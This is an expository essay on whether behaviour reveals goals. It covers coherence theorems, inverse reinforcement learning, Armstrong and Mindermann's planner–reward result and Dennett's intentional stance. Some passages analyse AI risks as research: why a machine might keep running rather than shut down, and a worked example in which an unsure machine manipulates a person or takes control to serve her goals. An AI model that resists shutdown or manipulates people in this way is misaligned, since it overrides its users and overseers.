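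In effect, the theorist says that the system believes it must do exactly what it does or lose any chance of success. This is the repaired policy-matching utility restated as a belief. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior, because an attribution can single out any deterministic policy, and only deterministic ones.

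The result changes if the system is compared only with others that have the same limitations. The companion paper adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a road with endless identical exits, who wants to take the second exit but can't remember passing the first. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who always continues never leaves. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the chance of taking the second is p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Flipping a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, and it succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver with memory would pass the first exit and take the second.

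McGregor and colleagues show that requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in doesn't exclude silly attributions either, because every system can meet this requirement if we put no limits on memory or other resources. If a policy is optimal for some environment, then after any series of actions and readings, what remains of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but the system has to update as if it had not yet succeeded.

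Suppose, for example, that a system needs at least one success. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to place X, and otherwise fails and leads to place Y. The system can't tell X from Y. Action A succeeds only in X, and action B succeeds only in Y. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, because the system has already succeeded if it is in X. Choosing A leaves the total chance at 90 percent, even though A is more likely than B to succeed on this step. The best policy therefore acts as if the system were certain to be in Y.

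A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, but one policy can have very different permissible attributions. A theorist might say that the cleaner thinks it is in an apartment and wants the floor clean, or that it thinks any deviation would ruin its chances of getting what it wants. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the second kind of explanation would ever be much use for a real agent. But their framework doesn't rank permissible attributions, and they suspect that a ranking would have to account for real systems' limited memory and computation.

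### What counts as the same outcome

The policy-matching utility treats every history as a separate outcome. One response is to assign utilities to states of the world, meaning how things are at one time, regardless of how they came about.

Defining utility over states rather than histories excludes some behavior. In an apartment that is always clean, sucking just keeps the vacuum cleaner where it is, so it has four possible policies. It can always stay put, always move, go to A and stay there, or go to B and stay there. Suppose each square has a utility, and these are added up over time with later steps counting for less. If one square has a higher utility, the only best policy is to go there and stay. If the squares have equal utility, all four policies are equally good. Always moving is therefore never the only best policy, but a utility function over histories could single out any of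 the four.

The restriction therefore rules out no behavior unless we also assume that the cleaner isn't indifferent, just as the budget test ruled out none without the assumption that more is better.

Whether utilities are assigned to states or to histories matters a great deal for arguments about AI. Imagine that a machine can either shut down now or keep running and later reach any one of three other final states. If we draw the utilities of the four final states at random from the same distribution, then three times out of four the machine must keep running to reach the best one. Alex Turner has proved more general results of this kind, in which most reward functions over states lead a farsighted agent to keep its options open. Utility functions over full sequences of observations and actions show no such tendency, because every first action begins equally many sequences.

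But the axioms allow a machine to care about more than snapshots, as people do. A runner who wants to win fairly cares about how the race went as well as who has the medal. Snapshots can also contain traces of the past. If the cleaner's wheels leave marks on the floor, a utility function over patterns of marks could reward almost any route. To exclude such functions, we would have to define snapshots coarsely enough to leave out the marks, and then decide what else to leave out.

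Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about people. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice can answer that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. He can then rank four outcomes consistently, from best to worst: home rather than Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home rather than the mountains.

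If everyone may draw distinctions like this whenever they need one, nobody's preferences can be inconsistent. Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in cowardice probably passes this test, but a difference in the day of the week usually wouldn't. The axioms can then rule out some preferences again, but only with a judgment, not supplied by the axioms, about which preferences are reasonable.

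Another solution is to ask Maurice whether he had the distinction in mind. We can't learn this from his choices, because each of his two ways of staying home is defined by what he turned down, so nobody can offer him a choice between them. This solution treats his preferences as more than a pattern in his choices, and it wouldn't help with the twitching robot.

### Where caring about outcomes could come from

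Yudkowsky objects that Shah's construction misses how the argument about AI is meant to work. In almost any training environment that scores a system on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly. A system could have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. Evolution puts similar pressure on animals, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

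Steven Byrnes answered that this adds a premise to the argument. Anyone who wants to show that a competent machine will gather resources and protect itself has to give a reason to think the machine cares about outcomes. The way developers train AI systems may well be such a reason, and Byrnes expects powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he bases that expectation on predictions about developers and training, which no theorem about consistent choice can replace.

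To illustrate the missing premise, Byrnes imagines teenagers playing a stock market game in class. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but they badly want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. Nobody would take the market's many easy profits. A critic replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players with more coherent strategies. This is a good point about markets, but it depends on someone in the class trying to make money, or at least trading as if they were.

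Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent but objects that a given behavior might still be unlikely. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and not only on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. For example, a creature on the ground may twitch because its urges conflict. If it can notice and correct the conflict, it has a reason to do so, and its behavior will change.

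Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 and can't go to the morning classes, although the $5 membership was available all along. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually works from preferences for a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. In that case the program, its makers and its users all have some reason to fix this.

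Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it started, but less conflicted. An agent that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on a price of twelve than come to value a particular sequence of trades. An agent that stops working against itself also gets more done, so Grace thinks pressure toward coherence is probably pressure toward goal-directed behavior. She doesn't claim to know how strong it is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not apply at all to a creature with nothing like preferences.

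When Grace and Shah compared their positions, they found little disagreement. Grace distinguished weak goals, where an agent sometimes has some drive toward something, from strong goals, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals toward strong ones. He had been arguing that intelligence doesn't guarantee even weak goals. They had seemed to disagree partly because "imply" allows no exceptions in logic but often means "make likely" in conversation.

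Richard Ngo was less satisfied, because Grace's argument relies on internal preferences without saying what they are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But this definition depends on behavior again, so Shah's construction applies. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use but thought that someone designing an artificial liver would learn nothing from its health points, and that designing an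 AI is more like designing a liver.

### When the description is worth using

The number of histories also makes most policies impossible to build. An arbitrary policy needs a separate entry for every history, and the vacuum cleaner, with twelve possibilities at each step, has more histories of 75 steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at 10⁸⁰. Any real machine must therefore follow a much shorter rule. But a short rule need not involve a goal, since a device as simple as a random number generator connected to some motors has none.

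In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that an observer can model anything as an expected utility maximizer, but argues that far fewer systems are *best* modeled that way, judging models by the length of the program needed to make the predictions. A program that predicts the twitching robot could just print "twitch" over and over. It could also simulate the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and choose the best one under a utility function that assigns 1 to the consequences that actually follow. The second program would be far longer and predict no better. A chess program, by contrast, is usually easier to predict as a player trying to win.

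On this view, a system's behavior is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts the behavior treats the system as a maximizer, or if treating the system as one is the most efficient way for a person to predict its behavior. The policy-matching utility function meets neither condition. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it."

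Shah replied that a system can be best modeled as a maximizer without being dangerous. Many people without technical training can best predict their laptop by supposing that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. An engineer has a better model of the laptop, but its behavior is the same. Fernandez accepts that efficiency depends on the observer's abilities and purposes, though these are fairly similar across people. Similarly, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed amount.

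## Why behavior does not separate goals from mistakes

The twitching robot has no goals. But even when we are sure that someone has goals, watching them may not tell us what the goals are. A person who eats cake every evening may love cake, or may want to give it up but keep failing. To infer goals from behavior, an observer has to decide how much of the behavior is error.

### Inferring goals from an agent that makes no mistakes

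Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the agent behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make its policy optimal. They derived an exact test, set out in Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function passes if, under it, the agent's action in every state leads on average to a future at least as valuable as any other action would.

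Many reward functions pass this test for any given policy, a problem Ng and Russell called *degeneracy*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any policy. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This method selects a reward function, but it doesn't show that the agent has those rewards.

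Suppose a host offers Nora one dessert every evening, either cake or fruit. She always takes the cake and leaves the fruit, and her choice doesn't affect what the host offers next. If she makes no mistakes, taking cake must be at least as rewarding for her as leaving it, and leaving fruit at least as rewarding as taking it. We can't tell whether she is glad or sorry when the cake appears, because adding 5 to the rewards for both taking it and leaving it wouldn't change what she does.

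Occasional lapses reveal more. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. If Nora takes the cake nine times out of ten, then under this model taking it is worth about 2.2 more to her than leaving it, since e^2.2 is about 9. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithms of such an agent's action probabilities always work as a reward function. Here they are about −0.1 for taking the cake and −2.3 for leaving it. Like the policy-matching utility, this reward function is copied from the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that no amount of data can rule out adjustments to the reward function based on a freely chosen number for each state.

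Seeing the agent in other surroundings can remove this ambiguity. If Nora could choose between a host who serves cake and one who serves fruit, we would learn which offer she prefers to receive. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two sufficiently different environments can determine a rational agent's rewards up to a constant. They also describe a practical use of the method, a project that estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But these inferences all assume that people mostly succeed in doing what they want.

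### When the agent may be making mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function R and a **planner** p. The reward function represents what the person wants, with every reward between −1 and 1. The planner maps each possible reward function to a policy, which specifies what the person would do if they had that reward function. All of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will belongs to the planner. A pair (p, R) is a **decomposition** of a policy π if p(R) = π.

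They also assume, in the observer's favor, that it already knows the person's surroundings and complete policy. The observer can then predict everything the person will do, so more watching can't help.

Two decompositions of Nora's policy are familiar from ordinary life. In the first, taking cake is worth 1 to her, taking fruit −1, and leaving either one 0, and her planner picks the best action. In the second, she wants to eat healthily, so taking cake is worth −1 and taking fruit 1, but her planner picks the worse action every time. Armstrong and Mindermann add three *degenerate* decompositions, which exist for any policy:

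| Planner | Take cake | Leave cake | Take fruit | Leave fruit | Why this gives Nora's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and always outputs Nora's policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It outputs "take cake, leave fruit" for any rewards |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 is more than 0, so take cake and leave fruit |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 is less than 0, so take cake and leave fruit |

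With the indifferent planner, Nora follows a routine and cares about nothing. With the greedy planner, she is perfectly rational and maximizes the policy-matching utility, now written as a reward function. With the anti-greedy planner, she consistently does what she hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalizes the indifferent planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy, since a planner can ignore its input. So Nora's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function. The other half of the theorem is that if a planner can output a policy, some reward function makes it do so.

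In a small version of the example, let taking cake and taking fruit each be worth −1, 0 or 1, and let leaving either be worth 0. This gives nine reward functions. A planner assigns one of four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners output Nora's policy. An observer who considers all planners equally likely therefore learns nothing about what she wants, even from seeing her whole policy. Taking the cake is evidence that she likes it only if we already think some planners are more likely than others.

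### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a machine now has to decide for Nora whether to take the cake. Its *regret* is the most reward she could have had minus the reward she gets. If taking the cake is worth −1 to her and leaving it is worth 1, then a machine that takes it has a regret of 2, the largest possible.

Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method guarantees a lower limit. If a machine takes the cake with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if she hates cake this much and 2(1 − q) if she loves it just as much, and at least one of these is always 1 or more.

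Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. For any policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Since a person's behavior excludes no reward function, a machine that knew everything Nora would ever do still couldn't guarantee a better result than a coin toss. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer saw little new in this step and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

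### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. An observer who uses this measure typically halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit of length.

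The degenerate decompositions might seem bound to lose, because they have to include everything Nora would do in every situation. But every decomposition already includes that information, since applying its planner to its reward function produces her policy. This allows us to turn even the simplest decomposition into a degenerate one:

1. Take the simplest decomposition of Nora's policy, whatever it is.
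2. Apply its planner to its reward function, which gives her policy.
3. Add the instruction "ignore all rewards and follow this policy," and set every reward to zero.

This gives the indifferent decomposition, which is longer only by the few instructions in the last two steps. For the greedy decomposition, the third step instead builds the policy-matching rewards and sets the planner to pick the highest reward. Changing the signs of both the planner and the rewards then gives the anti-greedy decomposition.

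Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, including the change of signs, adds more than c bits. Their Proposition 7 is that, in such a language, all three degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the simplest decomposition.

Proposition 8 is only about changing signs. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the two decompositions differ in complexity by at most c bits. For example, changing the signs in the decomposition where Nora likes cake and chooses well gives the one where she wants to eat healthily and always chooses badly.

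How much this proves depends on c. Simplicity can make one decomposition at most 8 times as likely as its rival if c is 3, but up to about a million times as likely if c is 20. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that each conversion takes only a short piece of code, but they don't calculate c. The same NeurIPS reviewer, commenting on an earlier draft, asked for an upper bound on c but expected the central claim to survive. Changing the signs probably makes only a tiny difference to the program's length. Engineers minimize a loss as readily as they maximize a reward, and a program that picks the lowest number doesn't need to be longer than one that picks the highest.

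Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favors the zero function, and requiring only the planner to be simple favors the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex still allows an explanation in which Nora habitually takes cake, with no reward either way, and leaves fruit because leaving it is rewarding. Counting running time penalizes the greedy planner if it has to run Nora's policy once for each possible action, but not the indifferent planner, which runs it only once. The greedy planner can also run it only once if it may read the reward function's code and find the policy inside.

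### The part that is still a conjecture

These propositions show that the degenerate decompositions are close to the simplest, but they don't show how complex the decomposition that people would endorse is. If that one were the simplest, an observer using Occam's razor would favor it, though perhaps only slightly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably more complex than the simplest (Conjecture 9).

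They offer three arguments. First, a believable account of Nora has to specify how far she falls short of her own goals in every situation, including how much irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. In the degenerate decompositions, her shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step, which takes almost no information to specify.

The second argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. An account of Nora's mistakes therefore includes information about the person giving it that her policy doesn't supply. Finally, people have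 tried for a very long time to find a simple rule that extracts someone's goals from their behavior, without success.

These arguments make it plausible that the endorsed decomposition is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy alone. The shortest way to record a chess program's moves in every possible game may be to write down the program, including its rule for scoring positions. Any degenerate decomposition would then have to contain that rule too, and would be slightly longer than the sensible one. If Nora's brain were organized this way, the conjecture would be false. But nobody has shown that the shortest description of a human policy divides into a planner and a reward function, and a brain that evolved piecemeal may well not divide that way. The failed search for a simple rule is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because nobody knows how to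 find the shortest program.

### Hidden preferences or no preferences

Someone could avoid these results by choosing an unusual programming language. Such a language could use the single character "0" for the endorsed decomposition of Nora's policy and require millions of characters for every other decomposition. But we could design this language only if we already knew what Nora wants.

Asking her doesn't help either. Speaking is an action, so her complete policy already includes everything she would say about her diet, and some planner would make her say it insincerely. Examining her program might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker, either because she wants money and thinks her cards are better than Bob's, or because she wants Bob to win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. We could tell which is true from Alice's algorithm if we knew what its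 variables stood for.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits best when someone has to decide which of Nora's conflicting wishes to serve. But for a mentalist, what she wants is an ordinary fact about her mind that her behavior doesn't reveal. The theorem is not evidence against such facts, just as the identical behavior of the two vacuum cleaners doesn't show that neither of them searches. For someone who defines preference by choice, Nora prefers taking cake to leaving it and has no hidden wish to act against. The theorem is consistent with both views. It is a problem only for someone who uses nothing but Nora's behavior as evidence and still wants to say that she might be making a mistake.

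The choice of decomposition matters once somebody acts on it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by Armstrong, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. The two theories make the same predictions, so an engineer could use either. Two decompositions of Nora's policy also make the same predictions, but a machine trying to give her what she wants would buy more cake if it used one and hide the cake if it used the other. A commenter on the post imagined a machine that notices how people behave once they have tried heroin, concludes that people want it, and treats not having tried it as a mistake.

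A machine that is unsure what Nora wants may gain by changing her behavior. Suppose that leaving her alone would score 10 on her likely reward function, while manipulating her into a new habit would score 9.9 on that function but 50 on a far-fetched alternative, in which she wanted the habit all along. If the machine gives the alternative a probability of 1 percent, manipulating her scores 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 50 = 10.3 on average, so it manipulates her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if she isn't fully rational, the machine gains by taking control even without such an alternative, because it can pursue her goals better than she does.

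### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these **normative assumptions**, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions and building them into the software that infers rewards.

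Very modest assumptions exclude the three degenerate decompositions of Nora's policy. We could assume that what she wants affects what she does, that she does better than someone choosing at random, and that her rewards depend on what she eats and not on whether she sticks to her policy. But she might still either like cake, or want to eat healthily and be weak-willed about dessert while doing better than chance in the rest of her life. If we assume that people choose well in simple, familiar situations, she probably likes cake. If she regrets the cake every morning, and we assume that her calm judgment then counts for more than a choice made with the plate in front of her, she probably wants to eat healthily. People hold both assumptions, and we can't tell from any record of her behavior which one to apply.

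### Attempts with weaker assumptions

Rohin Shah, who devised the twitching robot, later tested how much a program could learn about an agent's planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), he, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, using data from simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, or easily tempted by a small reward nearby. The researchers assumed that each agent used the same planner on every grid.

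This assumption still allows the change of signs, so the researchers added one of two others. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 grids with their rewards given. In the other, it was given no rewards but started out as a nearly optimal planner. They scored each inferred reward function by how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued that function.

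| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational agent | 80% |
| Assume a perfect agent | 67% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The last method was nearly useless for finding out what the agents wanted, but it predicted their moves well. For the perfect agent, it predicted 72 percent of moves on new grids correctly, against 64 percent for the same method with a near-optimal start. The better predictor inferred much worse rewards, as one would expect if behavior alone can't separate goals from mistakes. Learning the planner also reduced the share of the reward that the researchers recovered from the perfect agent, from 98 percent with an exact planning method to 87 percent with a network that learned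 from known rewards.

The alternative is to assume a particular model of human error. Any model simple enough to use will be partly wrong, because a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that even a very mild error in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. Sometimes even a correct model isn't enough. Many people discount the near future steeply and the far future less, so they change their plans as a temptation gets closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that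 the behavior of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which policy would serve them best.

Some recent papers narrow the answer only to a range. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) considers an analyst who doesn't know what an agent believes or what information it receives, but assumes that it chooses rationally. In one example, the agent's choice to wait is enough on its own to show that waiting reduces the payoff by at most a fifth, whatever the agent believed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation when its behavior only partly reveals how it models the world.

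*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect agents who share the same true rewards. For each agent, someone declares an upper limit on how far its behavior falls short of the best possible. These limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every agent stays within its limit, and it can recover the right set even if none of the agents is close to optimal. In this framework, rewards are never negative and add up to 1. If the host offers Nora cake and fruit equally often, her average shortfall per evening can't exceed 0.5 under any such rewards. A limit of 0.5 would therefore exclude nothing, while a limit of 0 would exclude any reward function that ranks leaving the cake above taking it. Equal rewards for every action satisfy any limit, so the method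 needs a further rule to avoid them.

People may also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero over time. It proves that an observer can learn at most which action is best for such a learner. If someone tries cake and fruit and settles on cake, they might like it slightly more or vastly more. An observer can learn more from a learner whose choices become Boltzmann-rational. If the learner ends up choosing cake three times as often as fruit, the difference between their rewards is about 1.1, since e^1.1 is about 3. But this calculation works only if the observer already knows how noisy the learner's choices are.

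*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines people who learn from distorted experience. Suppose a snack satisfies someone 40 percent of the time, but they remember half of their disappointments as satisfying. They will remember being satisfied 70 percent of the time (40 + 0.5 × 60), and will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose snack satisfies them that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that when a bias is fixed in this way, an observer who sees only the person's choices can't do better than guessing which of the two they are watching, however long they watch.

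Intervening can help if the bias grows with confidence, so that people who are surer an option is good are more likely to perceive its failures as successes. The observer makes the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for how many failures are needed. The test can't detect a fixed bias that only turns successes into failures, because people with that bias perceive the forced failures correctly. Nobody knows whether an observer could detect the confidence-dependent bias without intervening.

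In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the observer already knows what the person would do after any run of failures, so the intervention would add no information. The test works because Biechy and colleagues specify both candidate planners in advance. They assume that each person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, randomly draws a guess about each option's value from those beliefs, and takes the option with the highest guess.

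## The intentional stance: preferences as a useful description

In everyday life, people make strong normative assumptions about each other. They assume that others mostly know what is going on around them, want ordinary things, and act sensibly. These assumptions are never quite true, but they predict people's behavior very well, and Dennett based a theory of mind on that success.

### Three ways to predict

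Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system and calls them stances.

Taking the **physical stance** means predicting what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. In *Intentional Systems Theory*, Dennett (2007) gives the example of predicting that a stone will fall when you let go of it. You rely on the stone's weight and don't suppose that it wants to reach the ground.

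In the **design stance**, you ignore a thing's physical details and assume that it will work as designed. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But you need physics again to predict what the clock will do if somebody fills it with liquid helium, because it wasn't designed for that.

Someone who takes the **intentional stance** treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief can be about cheese.

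In principle, a repairman, a programmer and an opponent could all predict the same move by a chess computer. The repairman takes the physical stance and traces every current through the machine. The programmer takes the design stance and follows the program's instructions. The opponent takes the intentional stance and looks for the best move. The opponent's method is by far the quickest, but it assumes the most. The programmer's prediction can fail if the machine breaks down, and the opponent's can also fail if the program plays badly.

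Dennett gives the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

As a rule, the system ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has given it the chance to learn. You could easily learn what proportion of the people in a room wear glasses, but you probably won't unless you care. The basic desires are for things like survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and other desires are for the means to get them. A false belief or a harmful desire needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend.

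In an example from Dennett's *Intentional Systems*, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. We expect the mouse to go right because we assume that it has noticed both and wants to eat and stay alive. We can predict this without knowing anything about its training or its brain.

### From the lectern to the thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett claims that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word." The obvious worry is that everything would qualify. We could suppose that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move.

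Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew it would stay where it was, and we picked the beliefs and desires to match.

Dennett doesn't exclude the thermostat, though he treats it as the lowest case. It might have half a dozen beliefs, but they are hardly about temperature, because the same device connected to other equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it eyes that can spot shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until we can't imagine it doing anything except heating a building. Dennett finds no point in this series where real beliefs begin.

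The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this view credits thermostats with beliefs and desires too readily. He proposes a *unity condition*: we may explain behavior by beliefs and desires only if doing so groups together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The same stimulus always produces the same motion, so we learn nothing by adding that the creature wants food. Another animal finds food by sight, smell and sound, and gets it by digging, chasing and climbing. These episodes share only that the animal could get food by doing something and did it. We need the idea of getting food to describe what they have in common, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to say that the animal wants food.

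The same test can show what an animal wants. When a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb trees, the monkey might want them to believe that a leopard is near, or it might only want them to climb. If it also calls when the right response to a leopard is something other than climbing, that supports the first explanation, because the calls have in common the information about the leopard.

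### When a pattern is real

If the intentional stance is only a strategy, beliefs and desires might be useful fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares them to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of an object, but it helps physicists predict how the object will move. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center," the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He argues that centers of gravity are different because they help us describe something that is really there.

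To explain what "really there" means, Dennett uses pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. A program then changes some of the dots at random. Listing the dots one at a time takes 900 bits. A picture contains a pattern if some description of the picture is shorter than this list, whether or not anybody finds that description.

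Suppose nine dots are wrong. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so we can send the rule for the bars and then 90 bits of corrections. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, picking them out one by one would take 2,250 bits, but the most efficient code needs only about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the corrections take all 900 bits and the rule saves nothing.

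A pattern can thus be real and still have many exceptions. We often get our predictions about people wrong, for example, but we do far better than chance, with a tiny fraction of the calculation needed to predict what every molecule will do. Astrologers also describe patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbors on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid, and every cell is visible. Some arrangements of cells work as a computer, which could run a chess program. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. To predict the program's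 next move from the rules, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. We could instead work out the best move in the chess position and predict that the program will make it. This method might fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine. But if it usually works, there is a pattern in the grid that isn't apparent from a list of its cells.

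### Why the policy-matching utility fails the test

A short name like "Picture F" can replace the 900 bits only if the receiver knows which picture it stands for. Dennett points out that a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

The policy-matching utility is a naming scheme of this kind, since writing it out means writing out the policy. If the policy follows a short rule, the utility can be short too, because it can include the rule. But the rule alone already describes the behavior, so adding that the system wants to follow it only makes the description longer. By contrast, "it wants to win" and the rules of chess fit on a page, and together they narrow down a good program's moves in positions nobody has seen.

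Length alone is a weak objection, though, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that adding very few bits can turn the simplest account of a policy into a degenerate one. The stronger objection, which also excluded the lectern, is that the policy-matching utility predicts nothing we didn't already know. To write one for a chess program, we would in practice have to assume that the program wants to win. The philosopher James McAllister finds two criteria for real patterns in Dennett's work: a short description and *projectability*, meaning that the pattern can be extended to new cases.

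### Davidson, Lewis and the principle of charity

**Interpretationism** is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) names Dennett and Davidson as the view's leading defenders. Dennett starts from predicting behavior, while Davidson starts from understanding a stranger's language.

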